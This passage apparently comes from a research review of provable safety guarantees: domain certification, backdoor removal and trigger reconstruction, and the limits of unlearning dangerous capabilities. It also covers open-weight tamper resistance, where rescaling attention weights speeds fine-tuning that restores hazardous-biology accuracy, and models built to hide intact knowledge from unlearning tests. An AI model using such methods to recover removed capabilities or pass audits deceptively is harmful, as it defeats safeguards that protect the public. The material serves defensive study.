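Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The general models had 2 billion or 8 billion parameters, and the guides had 34 million to 184 million. When they set k so that the check rejected 10% of permitted texts, in all three domains 95% of off-topic texts had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰.

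A developer would more likely choose ε first and then see how many permitted answers the system rejects. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and a single attempt, the system rejected 15% of permitted answers to medical questions. Allowing five attempts roughly halved the rejections over a wide range of thresholds, while making the bound only five times as large.

On PubMedQA, a test of questions about biomedical research, the general model alone scored 73.4%. In the certified version, an answer counts only if the model chooses the right option and the check accepts the full written answer. The score fell to 66.7% at ε = 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. On medical questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, the certified score was only 37.1% at ε = 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. With a looser threshold, the same system scored 65%, so the check caused much of the loss. The researchers attribute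 the loss to differences between the exam and the guide's training text.

Using the guide alone would be safer but much less useful. In a toy test that involved sorting sequences, the guide, a small model trained only on permitted examples, produced a valid sequence 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model.

The guide can also accept an answer that doesn't fit the question. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax chatbot says "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due. The same answer would pass if someone asked how often to shower. The guide may also be unable to tell a correct medical statement from its opposite, so the certificate covers an answer's topic but not its accuracy.

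The certificate covers the whole deployed system, but L's weights are unchanged. L can still explain tax fraud, and anyone who obtains the weights can run L without the check.

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, use a similar idea to stop language models from copying copyrighted books. Their safe model was trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, they mix its predictions with those of a more capable model, giving the capable model as much weight as a fixed budget allows. The method saves unused budget for later tokens and starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks memorized. It closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the two models. With Llama 3.1 70B and a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters, generation took about 1.1 times as long.

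The main version of the guarantee limits the average divergence from the safe model, which is weaker than limiting the divergence for each answer. If the limit is 50 bits, a passage that the safe model would write with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ could still appear about 5% of the time.

Without a reference model, a verifier can still bound the outputs of an unmodified model, but the bounds may only confirm that the model is unsafe. *BEAVER* (2025) bounds outputs one prompt at a time, then samples prompts to draw conclusions about their whole distribution. In a privacy test of five models, it certified with 95% confidence that each model had more than a 10% chance of revealing an address from leaked Enron data in at least 42% of adversarial contexts.

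### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from an outside company. The detector is accurate on ordinary filings, but the company can make it approve any filing by slightly changing how the address is written, and it charges tax evaders to do this. Earlier research showed that a supplier can sometimes plant a backdoor that nobody can detect without breaking standard encryption.

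The defence doesn't need to detect what it removes. It builds on research from the 1980s into programs that correct their own errors. Suppose an addition program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, such as 7, and uses the program to compute 20 + 7, then 30 − 7, then the sum of the two results. Each of the three calls has a 15% chance of error, so the final answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. After many repetitions with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right, even if the program always gets 20 + 30 wrong when given it directly.

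Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models whose correct output is close to a linear function, such as a credit score that is a weighted sum of the entries in an application. To score one application, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through it, runs the model on them, fits a line to the two scores and uses it to calculate the application's score. She repeats this with other lines through the application and takes the median result.

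Suppose the correct score for this application is 40, but a backdoor raises it to 90 for the application and everything close to it. The defender queries the model only at points 4 and 5 units away, where it gives the correct scores of 48 and 50. The score rises by 2 per unit of distance, so the score at the application is 48 − 4 × 2 = 40.

The proof requires the supplied model to be accurate on most inputs, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The supplier can therefore have corrupted only a small share of inputs. The defender chooses the points to query so that each one, taken separately, is equally likely to be anywhere in the permitted region. Each point therefore rarely lands on a corrupted input, whichever inputs the supplier chose. Randomized smoothing, a common defence, lacks this protection because it queries points near the application, and the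 supplier can corrupt all of those.

Linearity makes the distant scores informative. If the correct answer for every input were an independent coin flip, the correct answers for other inputs would reveal nothing about this one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in this case, queries to the supplier's model are no more useful than ordinary labelled examples, up to a constant factor, so the defender might as well train a new model.

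Extending the line magnifies small errors. In the example, the result is five times the nearer score minus four times the farther one, so errors of up to 0.1 in each score can become an error of 0.9. The magnification grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, n, because random points in many dimensions tend to lie near the edge of the region, close together relative to their distance from the application. The supplier can control where the result falls within the margin of error. If the noise in the true labels is benign, a refined method reduces the magnification to about n^0.9 and prevents the supplier from shifting the average result, but it needs some labelled data.

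For a polynomial of degree d, the defender fits a curve through d + 1 points on the line. This can multiply the error by about (nd²)^d. With n = 100 inputs and d = 3, that factor is about 730 million, ignoring constants, so the supplied model must be extremely precise on most inputs.

These methods correct one answer at a time. For functions of yes-or-no inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues can instead produce a complete clean model. If the inputs are coded as +1 and −1, every function is a weighted sum of products of inputs. Suppose every nonzero weight in the correct function is at least 0.3 in size, and the supplied model is accurate enough that all its weights are within 0.1 of the correct ones. In the supplied model, products that belong in the function have weights of at least 0.2 in size, and the rest have weights of at most 0.1. The defender therefore finds the same list of products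 whichever accurate model the supplier chose, and she estimates their weights from her own data. Except with negligible probability, the clean model contains no trace of the supplier's choices. The proof covers shallow decision trees, among other functions, but with these numbers it requires the supplied classifier to be wrong on at most about 0.06% of inputs.

All these proofs assume that the inputs are spread evenly over a known region. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

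*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a result that applies to language models, but the result is about reconstructing the rule that triggers a backdoor, not removing the behaviour. The proof covers attackers who plant the backdoor only through the labels of training examples. The model learns to recognize triggers from this training, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training to get her own trigger detector. She still has to obtain the examples, and the proof excludes backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct the trigger rule of every backdoor that was effective for the attacker.

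### What these proofs depend on

The five parts of each certificate show how different the guarantees are. The last column describes the basic method for linear functions.

| Part | Concept scrubbing | Domain certification | Backdoor removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it removes | Linear information about a concept in each layer's input | Almost all chance of giving a particular off-topic answer | The effect of a backdoor on the answer |
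| Standard of comparison | The best constant guess | The guide's probability of writing that answer | A clean function that doesn't depend on the supplied model |
| Who might get around it | Linear predictors that read one layer's input | Users who can write any prompt but can't bypass the check | A supplier who chooses the model and the input to attack, but not the correct function |
| Inputs covered | The sample used to fit the edits | Every prompt, for any answer whose bound the developer computes | Every input in a known region |
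| Allowed error | None on that sample | T × 2^(kN) × G(y) | A fixed margin, with a negligible chance of exceeding it |

All three need an exactly defined target, whether it is a label for each token, a string of text or the value of a function. Domain certification and backdoor removal also need something trustworthy to compare the model with. If the guide's medical training text accidentally includes instructions for tax fraud, the guide may give them a high probability. The bound would still be correct, but it could be too high to be useful. If the correct credit score is far from linear, the backdoor method will still extend a straight line and may return a badly wrong score. The defender can easily test the supplied model's accuracy, but in general she has to assume that the correct function has the right structure.

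The proofs also assume that the deployed system doesn't change. Concept scrubbing, domain certification and the line-based backdoor methods act each time the model runs, so their certificates hold only while the edits, the check or the correction procedure stay in place. The method for yes-or-no inputs instead produces a new model, but its certificate doesn't cover that model after further training.

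## Why the proofs do not carry over to capabilities

Every proof about sex in the bank's models starts from a column of data that records each applicant's sex, which lets an auditor compare averages, measure covariances and test for independence. The proofs also rely on a definite standard of comparison and on a model that nobody changes afterwards. A developer who wants to certify that a language model can't help make a nerve agent will find all three conditions hard to meet.

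### A capability has no column

A capability is an open-ended set of tasks, and someone has to decide which tasks belong to it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers usually replace a request to remove something abstract, such as a capability, with a request to remove sample texts they construct for the purpose. A proof would then cover the samples, and the capability only as far as the samples represent it.

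Yoon and colleagues show how much choice goes into defining such a set. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Forgetting Stephen King could mean forgetting his life, his novels, quotations from them or the film adaptations. Even with a database of linked facts, someone has to decide how many links the deletion should follow. Yoon and colleagues don't object to such policies, only to calling their enforcement "machine unlearning", a term they reserve for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data.

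One can reply that a policy becomes a variable once it is written down as a task. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. For a task with inputs X and correct answers Y, they call removal complete if I(Y; Z) = 0, where Z is the model's representation of the input. This is the condition for perfect erasure of sex, with the correct answer in place of sex.

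Requiring the representation to be independent of what is removed is much more destructive for a capability. A loan application usually leaves some doubt about the applicant's sex, but a question often determines its answer completely. Any representation from which the question "What is 17 × 23?" can be recovered also contains the answer, 391, because a predictor can do the multiplication. To make the representation independent of the answers, the developer has to destroy at least part of the question. The model might then be unable to translate the question into French, or to recognize it as one it should refuse. A weaker condition, such as linear guardedness, avoids this damage, but the model's later layers can compute more than a linear predictor can.

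A certificate for one task also doesn't cover tasks that nobody specified. Many safety evaluations use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Bogen and colleagues point out that these questions don't test whether a model can reach a dangerous answer by reasoning through a longer exchange.

### Retained knowledge may be enough

Even if the developer draws a boundary and deletes every document inside it, the model may still be able to work out what those documents contained. Bogen and colleagues observe that a high school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and that deleting all of it would probably go too far.

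The bank has a similar problem with proxies for sex, but its data has a column for sex, so it can measure how well its permitted inputs predict sex. Nobody has a list of all the combinations of facts from which a model could rebuild a capability.

Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. This excluded Disney's own pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces images that resemble him because the training data included personal photographs in which he appears.

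Users can also supply what the developer removed. If someone pastes a deleted paper into the prompt, the model can apply its remaining skills to the contents. Another user may already have a recipe for a toxic molecule and need only an explanation of one difficult step, or the details of a single reaction that is harmless by itself. Bogen and colleagues conclude that the ability to make the molecule isn't a property of the model alone, since it depends on what the user knows. If they are right, a certificate about the model alone can't show that the ability is absent.

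*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tested whether models can rebuild algorithms they have unlearned. Two Qwen models with 4 billion parameters each and a Gemma model with 12 billion first unlearned 20 well-known algorithms. Depending on the model, an average of 90% to 96% of answers to probe questions then revealed nothing about the unlearned algorithm. Without hints, at least one model recovered each of 11 algorithms, and none recovered the other nine. With one level of hints, one of the Qwen models did better on average after unlearning than before.

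The researchers acknowledge that the unlearning may have been incomplete, so the models may have used remnants of the old knowledge in some of the 11 recoveries. The nine failures come from small models, so they are weak evidence about what a stronger model could rebuild.

A defender of the retrained reference can argue that such rebuilding isn't a failure if a model trained without the documents could do the same. Yoon and colleagues accept this, and also that a retrained model may answer "forgotten" questions from other sources in the retain set, or invent answers because it lacks the evidence. That is reasonable for a copyright owner who wants her work out of the training data, but it would leave a developer worried about nerve agents with a valid certificate for a model that is as dangerous as before.

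Removing the forget set's influence also removes a capability when the forget set is the capability's only source. The clearest case is a backdoor that an attacker created by adding a few training examples, since a model retrained without those examples would not have the backdoor. Yoon and colleagues cite tests in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such backdoors when the forget set consisted entirely of the attacker's examples.

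### Retraining as an impractical standard

Nobody is likely to retrain a large language model to check a deletion. Retraining is too expensive, the developer may not have kept the training pipeline or a record of where the data came from, and outside auditors can't see the data. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a retrained model can't serve as a direct reference for language models. They propose aiming instead for a model that no longer memorizes the content of the forget set and preserves everything else.

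Yoon and colleagues answer the same objection by arguing that a definition can be correct even when checking it is impractical. An easier test doesn't solve the original problem, and giving it the old name hides which guarantee the developer is claiming. They would accept a proxy for the reference if the developer states and justifies it. The proxy could be a checkpoint saved before the model saw the forget set, a repeat of only the fine-tuning stage that used it, or a smaller model retrained in full. A developer without a proxy should claim only that the model no longer discloses the content.

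Whether a removal counts as successful can depend on the standard chosen. With the unauthorized mathematical traces, "preserve everything else" could protect a general skill that a model retrained without them might lack. Yoon and colleagues' answer therefore usefully separates two claims, but it proves neither. A small retrained model is also a poor proxy for what the full model would have learned, because it may lack a capability that appears only in large models. And if the developer can't say which documents gave the model a capability, they don't know what to leave out of the retraining.

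### The same data in a different order

Developers train language models in stages, for example on general text, then on instructions, then on refusals, and changing the order produces a different model. Even a developer who could afford to retrain would therefore have to choose an order. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether one unlearning method can make models trained in different orders all behave like a single retrained reference.

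Local methods use only gradients computed on the forget set. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to increase the loss on the forget set. Local methods are popular for language models because they need little compute, but in *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) found no theory that guarantees gradient ascent and its variants remove the forget set's influence.

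A model with a single weight w shows the difficulty. Training on data set A pulls w towards 2, training on B pulls it towards 4, and each stage moves it half of the way. Starting from 0, A followed by B gives 1 and then 2.5. B followed by A gives 2, and A then leaves it at 2. Training on A alone gives 1, which is the reference for deleting B. Gradient ascent on B's loss, (w − 4)², with a step size of 0.05 increases the distance from 4 by 10% at every step:

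| Steps of gradient ascent | A, then B | B, then A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 1.07 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 1.08 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 30 | −22.2 | −30.9 | 8.7 |

One model passes the reference value of 1 after about seven steps and the other after about four. The two models' values always differ by at least 0.5, so at every step at least one of them is 0.25 or more from the reference.

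Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression with many weights. Both models receive the same kind of update, and subtracting one update from the other cancels the labels of the forget set. This leaves

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀,

where Δₜ is the difference between the two models' weights after t steps, and M depends only on the step size and the inputs in the forget set. Multiplying by I + M stretches the difference in every direction that those inputs span and leaves it unchanged in all others. If the training data come from continuous distributions, the two models differ in the stretched directions with probability one. Their predictions on a large enough test set therefore end up moving apart exponentially.

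The common reference fails because of the triangle inequality. If both models were within ε of the reference, measured by the average squared difference in predictions, they would be within 4ε of each other. If they are farther apart than that, at least one is more than ε from the reference.

Much of the exponential growth comes from gradient ascent itself. In the example, it eventually drives each model away from every fixed value, whatever the model's history, so a sensible developer would stop early. She might stop each model when its loss on B reaches 9, the loss of the reference. This works with one weight, but it requires knowing the reference's loss, and with many weights, matching that loss doesn't ensure that the model matches the reference in every direction. The theorem covers only long runs of gradient ascent on linear models, so the case against short runs on language models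 depends on experiments.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four data sets: general instructions, facts about fictitious authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They put the refusals first, second, third or last and kept the other three sets in a fixed order. They then made every model unlearn the refusals, using gradient ascent or one of two gentler variants.

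The table gives the results of gradient ascent for the two largest models. "Forgetting" is the fall in the average log probability of 21 refusal phrases, and "mathematics" is the change in accuracy on school problems.

| Position of refusals | Llama 13B, forgetting | Llama 13B, mathematics | Qwen 14B, forgetting | Qwen 14B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | +0.12 | 0.12 | +0.06 |
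| Second | 0.33 | +0.19 | 1.37 | −0.08 |
| Third | 0.62 | +0.19 | 2.70 | −0.23 |
| Last | 0.15 | +0.36 | −0.86 | +0.01 |

In both models, the effect on mathematics accuracy varies by over 20% with the position of the refusals, even with the same data and unlearning method. Models forgot least when the refusals came last in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. In Qwen 14B, gradient ascent on refusals that the model had just learned made those refusals more likely. Because of the cost, Yu and colleagues repeated the runs with other random seeds only for their two smallest models, so chance may explain some of the variation in the table.

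The order of training also affected whether unlearning one wording of a response suppressed another. In a separate test, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned three responses to each of 40 unsafe prompts: a refusal and two differently worded offers to help. The researchers tried all six orders, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the two offers. In the two orders where the model had learned the targeted wording first, both offers became less likely than the refusal. In the other four, only the targeted wording became less likely. A developer who doesn't know the order can't tell in advance whether she will remove a behaviour or only one way of phrasing it.

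The theorem doesn't apply to methods that use retained data, prepare for deletion during training or assume more access to the model and its data. Most of the certified unlearning methods described earlier are exempt for one of these reasons. For example, noisy fine-tuning uses retained data, and replaying a logged training run fixes the order and therefore the reference. According to Yu and colleagues, a method can have at most two of three properties: being local, working without knowledge of the training history, and matching the retrained model. They add that methods that use retained data scale badly because more varied data usually require a larger sample. The exempt methods also start from a known forget set, so they are more useful for deleting documents than for deleting a skill.

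### A model that its users can retrain

Perfect erasure protects the bank because its later products use only the edited representation. People who download a language model's weights, however, can retrain the layers that produce the representation, and the text entering those layers still contains everything it did before.

Rosati and colleagues prove that removing information does not guarantee that such retraining will be slow. For example, suppose a model outputs c·w·x, where x is the input, w is a trainable weight and c is a fixed number. The correct output is x, but the developer releases the model with w = 0. The output is then zero for every input, so it contains no information about the correct answer.

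An attacker now fine-tunes w on the input x = 1 with the loss ½(cw − 1)². At w = 0 the gradient is −c, so one gradient descent step with learning rate 0.01 raises w to 0.01c and the output to 0.01c².

| c | Output at release | w after one step | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The two models had identical outputs at release. After one step, the second has recovered completely, while the first would need 459 steps to reach 0.99. A small c doesn't protect the first model either, because an attacker can recover it in one step by using a step size of 1.

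Rosati and colleagues define recovery time as the number of updates an attacker needs to bring the loss below a chosen level. A certificate of resistance is a lower bound on that number. If the bound depends only on how much information remains in the model, it must hold for every model with that amount of information, so it can't exceed the recovery time of the fastest one. At zero information, the fastest model recovers in one update, so the bound is at most one update, which is useless as a guarantee.

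The result covers both removal that makes the representation independent of the correct answers and removal that excludes the forget set from training, so that the weights are independent of it. The certificate fails even if the model must remain useful, because the construction can include a separate part that performs a useful task and that neither the removal nor the attack changes.

Language models contain many numbers that act like c. An attention layer computes a "query" and a "key" for each token, and these affect its output only through their products. Multiplying the query weights by 8 and dividing the key weights by 8 leaves the model's answers unchanged but alters how far each training step moves those answers. Anyone with the weights can do this in one pass, without data or training.

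Rosati and colleagues tried it on two 6.9-billion-parameter models from Deep Ignorance, a project that filters hazardous material out of training data to make models harder to misuse. One was trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. In the attack, they fine-tuned each model on 1,173 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, for 293 updates, and tested it on 100 other questions.

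| Model | Query weights multiplied by | Updates to reach 60% on training questions (median) | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Without rescaling, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one. Rescaling it closed the gap on the training questions, and rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made that model the slowest of all. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance after accounting for rescaling. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that recovery time depends on the scale. They didn't look for a scale that would speed up the unfiltered model, and the rescaled filtered model still finished six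 points behind the unfiltered model on new questions.

A second experiment reproduces the c·w·x example in a language model. The researchers froze Pythia 160M and added a small trainable component, set to produce a representation of exactly zero for every input. They made 14 versions with identical outputs but different internal scales, then trained each to sort news articles into four categories. At full scale, the median run reached 70% accuracy after one update. At a fiftieth of that scale, it took 306 updates, and at smaller scales no run reached 70% within 500 updates. As with c, the effective step size grows with the square of the scale, so an attacker can cancel the slowdown by choosing a larger step.

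A model can relearn a capability quickly even if the removal worked. Rosati and colleagues trained a tiny BERT model to recognize two news categories, then scrubbed them from its representations. The model relearned the categories in about 250 updates. An ordinary pretrained copy without this training needed only about 75, though it was much worse at the categories the scrubbed model had kept. General language knowledge can therefore be enough for fast learning. In a single run, rescaling the scrubbed model's queries and keys cut its recovery time from 280 updates to 25.

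The order of training also matters, even when the amount of information stays the same. Suppose a model has one weight, starting at 0, and sees one harmful example whose label is +1 or −1, along with 20 safe examples whose label is 0. Each step moves the weight halfway to the label. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at +0.5 or −0.5. If it comes first, the safe examples shrink the weight to less than a millionth, but the harmful label can still be read from its sign. An attacker who retrains the weight on the harmful example with a step size of 0.1 brings the loss, half the squared error, below 0.1 after two updates if that example came last and eight if it came first. In tests on Pythia 160M, recovery was also faster when the target material came late in training. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that recently learned material is the hardest to unlearn.

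Rosati and colleagues point out that none of this invalidates a proof about a model that stays fixed. A company that keeps its weights secret and offers no fine-tuning can still rely on such a proof. A company that releases the weights needs a different certificate that limits how much progress an attacker can make at every point of every permitted attack. It would have to specify which weights the attacker may train, with what algorithm, step sizes, and resources, and it would have to hold for the fastest-training version of the model that the attacker can reach by rescaling. Measuring the model's sensitivity to training at release isn't enough, because the sensitivity can change during the attack. Rosati and colleagues prove conditions under which an attack must succeed within a certain number of steps, but a developer needs a proof that no permitted attack can succeed within a given number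 of steps.

That number would also have to be very large. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, running that many may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

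## What experiments on language models show

No proof yet covers the removal of capabilities, so developers have to judge it by experiment. The most direct experiment compares an unlearned language model with a retrained reference. Retraining a large model costs too much, but researchers can make the comparison with small models and a few invented facts.

### Forgetting four invented facts

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, made the comparison with nine open models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They continued each model's training on ordinary text mixed with eight invented facts, four to forget and four to keep. The retrained reference went through the same training without the four facts to forget. Because the other four facts must be kept, a developer can't solve the task by going back to the model from before the extra training.

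They repeated this with five random seeds for each model, which gave 45 cases. Each case has a base model (before the extra training), an original model (after it), a retrained reference and 16 or 20 unlearned candidates. The 820 candidates came from five unlearning methods at various settings.

The researchers measured how well the model knew a fact by its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Loss is measured in nats, and each additional nat means the probability is about 2.7 times lower. A low loss on a fact the model was supposed to forget means it still knows that fact.

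A common test of unlearning is whether the candidate's outputs match the reference's on the wordings used in training. Yang and Yeung took candidates that seemed adequate by this test and tried them on new wordings of the same facts. The candidates' loss was on average 2.82 nats lower than for facts they had never learned, so they gave the right answers about 17 times the probability expected if they had never learned them. The unlearning had suppressed responses to particular sentences without removing the facts.

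Methods that train on particular wordings, such as gradient ascent, were especially likely to leave knowledge that showed up on new wordings. This happened in between 77% and 87% of their candidates. Methods that edit the weights more directly, for example by subtracting the weight change caused by learning the facts, made models forget the facts across wordings but did more damage to the facts the models were supposed to keep.

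### A certificate that the reference fails

Yang and Yeung's original certificate required a candidate to pass three tests:

1. **Screen:** the candidate shows no significant sign of remaining knowledge on new wordings.
2. **Retention:** its loss on the facts to keep is at most 0.5 nats.
3. **Round trip:** after retraining on the forgotten facts, its outputs on the facts to keep and on ordinary text are within 0.5 nats of the original model's. The idea is that deleting and relearning should lead back to the starting point, whereas collateral damage would remain.

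The screen compares the four forgotten facts with 16 invented facts that no model was trained on. For each fact, it calculates the difference between the candidate's loss and the base model's. The candidate fails if these differences are significantly lower for the forgotten facts than for the other 16.

The number of unseen facts matters more than one might expect. Four forgotten facts can occupy 4,845 different sets of positions in a ranking of 20, so the smallest p-value the test can produce is 1/4,845, or about 0.0002. With 20 candidates tested together at the 5% level, the most suspicious one needs a p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which is achievable. With only four unseen facts, there are 70 possible sets of positions and the smallest p-value is 0.014. The screen could then never reject anyone, even a candidate that had forgotten nothing. In general, with m forgotten facts, n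 unseen facts, K candidates and significance level α, the screen can reject a candidate only if

C(m + n, m) ≥ K/α,

where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. The screen rejected none of the 820 candidates with four unseen facts and 498 with 16. Adding unseen facts is cheap, because the models only have to be tested on them.

Only three of the 820 candidates passed all three tests. To check whether the unlearning methods were at fault, Yang and Yeung ran the same tests on the retrained reference. Of the 45 cases, it passed the screen in 43, the retention test in 11 and the round-trip test in seven, and it qualified for the full certificate in only one.

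The problem was the thresholds, which even the original model often failed to meet. It had been trained on the facts to keep, but it passed the retention test in only four cases because models of this size had not memorized those facts well enough. It failed its own round-trip test in 31 cases because further training changes a model's outputs even when the model has already learned the material, and longer training generally changes them more.

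The researchers then set new limits based on how much results vary between retraining runs. They retrained the reference three times for one case in each of the five model families. The 90th percentile of the difference in loss on a single fact between runs was 0.82 to 2.92 nats, depending on the family. Under the recalibrated test, a candidate's median change in loss on the forgotten facts must differ from the reference's by no more than this amount, with similar allowances for retention and the round trip. The test certified 38 candidates in 15 of the 45 cases.

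That result depends heavily on the noise. Of the 38 candidates, 29 were Qwen models, whose retraining runs varied most. A tolerance of 2.92 nats allows the probability of a right answer to differ by a factor of about 18. That is as large as the gap that revealed remaining knowledge in the earlier comparison. When Yang and Yeung applied the smallest tolerance, 0.82 nats, to every family, only four candidates passed, in four cases.

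The recalibrated test also requires the retrained reference, so a developer who could run it would already have done the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. The test is more useful for studying other criteria. In the 15 cases, the candidates that the common criterion ranked best were on average 5.17 nats from the reference on new wordings, a factor of about 180 in probability. The candidates that the recalibrated test chose were 0.80 nats away, but Yang and Yeung acknowledge that this is partly because the test selects for closeness on that measure.

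### Models that hide intact knowledge

To find out what their tests could miss, Yang and Yeung built models whose knowledge they knew was intact. One was the original model with a fixed penalty on the scores of the answers to be forgotten. It passed the screen alone in 28 of the 45 cases, because the screen detects only too little forgetting. It still passed the full set of output-only tests in 12 cases, where the penalty happened to bring its loss close to the reference's.

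Another model sent any question that named a forgotten subject to the base model and every other question to the original model. The screen detected this arrangement in 35 of 45 cases. It worked by picking up a mismatch: the extra training had also changed the original model's answers about unseen facts, but the answers about forgotten facts came from the base model and showed no such change.

Yang and Yeung therefore offer their certificate only for models produced by ordinary unlearning methods, not for models designed to pass the test. Retraining the penalized model on the forgotten facts would expose it, because the model would recover them almost immediately, but a test that examines only outputs can't include retraining.

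### When the right amount of forgetting is knowable

A developer without a retrained reference also has to decide how much forgetting is enough. The developer can observe each candidate's loss on the forgotten facts, its round-trip result, and the losses on unseen facts, but not the reference's loss on the forgotten facts. Yang and Yeung prove that, under two assumptions, a rule can always pick an adequate candidate using these observations if and only if they determine the reference's loss.

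Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Mara Lind, an invented novelist, writes in Danish. Candidate A has a loss of 1 nat on this fact, and candidate B has a loss of 8 nats, about the same as losses on unseen facts.

| What the retained data contain | Reference's loss | Right choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Lind | 8 | B |
| An article about her prize for Danish fiction | 1 | A |

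Suppose two situations have different values of τ, but everything the developer observes, X, is the same in both. Any rule must then pick the same candidate in both. If no candidate is adequate for two different values of τ, that choice is wrong in at least one of them, so no rule can always pick an adequate candidate when X doesn't determine τ.

If X does determine τ, the developer can discard every candidate with a loss below τ and choose the remaining candidate with the best round-trip result. This works if the best round trip always identifies a candidate close to the reference. Yang and Yeung describe both assumptions as strong. The second has some support from TOFU, a standard benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. In six of seven comparisons between candidates that had forgotten roughly the same amount, the candidate closer to the reference also had the better round trip.

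For truly arbitrary facts, τ can be set from the loss on unseen facts of the same kind, because a model that never saw the forgotten facts should have an equally high loss on them. This fails on TOFU, where the official retrained reference has a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, while unseen questions have losses of about 8. The reference's loss is lower because the retained answers make the style and content of the forgotten ones easier to guess. With τ set this way, the screen rejected all 16 candidates in each of three runs, because none could reach a loss that even the reference doesn't reach.

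Yang and Yeung propose a way to recognize, without retraining, when a retrained model could still infer a fact from the retained evidence. Their method gives the base model that evidence in its prompt and measures how much higher its loss is than the original model's. A small difference suggests that a retrained model could infer the fact. In a controlled test with 25 retrained reference models, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true differences.

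The estimate requires someone to find the relevant evidence first. That is feasible for a fact about a novelist, but the evidence for a dangerous skill in chemistry may be spread over thousands of harmless documents. A developer can't know τ without knowing how much a retrained model could infer from those documents.

### Evidence for the person who asked for deletion

A customer who asks a company to delete her data can't inspect its models, and may want evidence that something has changed. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) propose a measure called auditability. The company calculates how much less probable each answer is under the unlearned model than under the original. If these gaps are large for the deleted data and small for the retained data, the company can show that it treated the deleted data differently. Auditability is the AUROC for telling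 the two sets apart by their gaps.

One study compared eleven unlearning methods on four qualities: auditability, how much of the deleted content is missing from the model's answers, how much retained content the model still gives, and how hard it is for an outsider to tell from the answers which data was deleted. No method did well on all four. The table shows scores for four of the methods on the largest TOFU deletion, 10% of the data, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

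| Method | Forgetting | Retention | Privacy of the deletion | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, which teaches the model to say it doesn't know | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| RMU, which disrupts internal representations | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| NPO, a gentler relative of gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| CEU, which suppresses the correct words | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
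| Average of all eleven | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Average after Tiwary and colleagues' procedure | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Their procedure has two stages. GapWiden trains the unlearned model further until the gap for deleted answers is about 6 nats, a factor of roughly 400 in probability, while keeping the gap for retained answers near zero. Only methods with poor auditability need this stage. It makes the deletion easier for outsiders to detect, so GapVeil then hides the difference:

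1. The original model writes an answer.
2. The system compares the answer's probability under the original and unlearned models.
3. If the gap is below a threshold, the user receives the answer.
4. Otherwise the original model tries again without the content words it has already used, up to three times. If every attempt fails, the user receives the one with the smallest gap.

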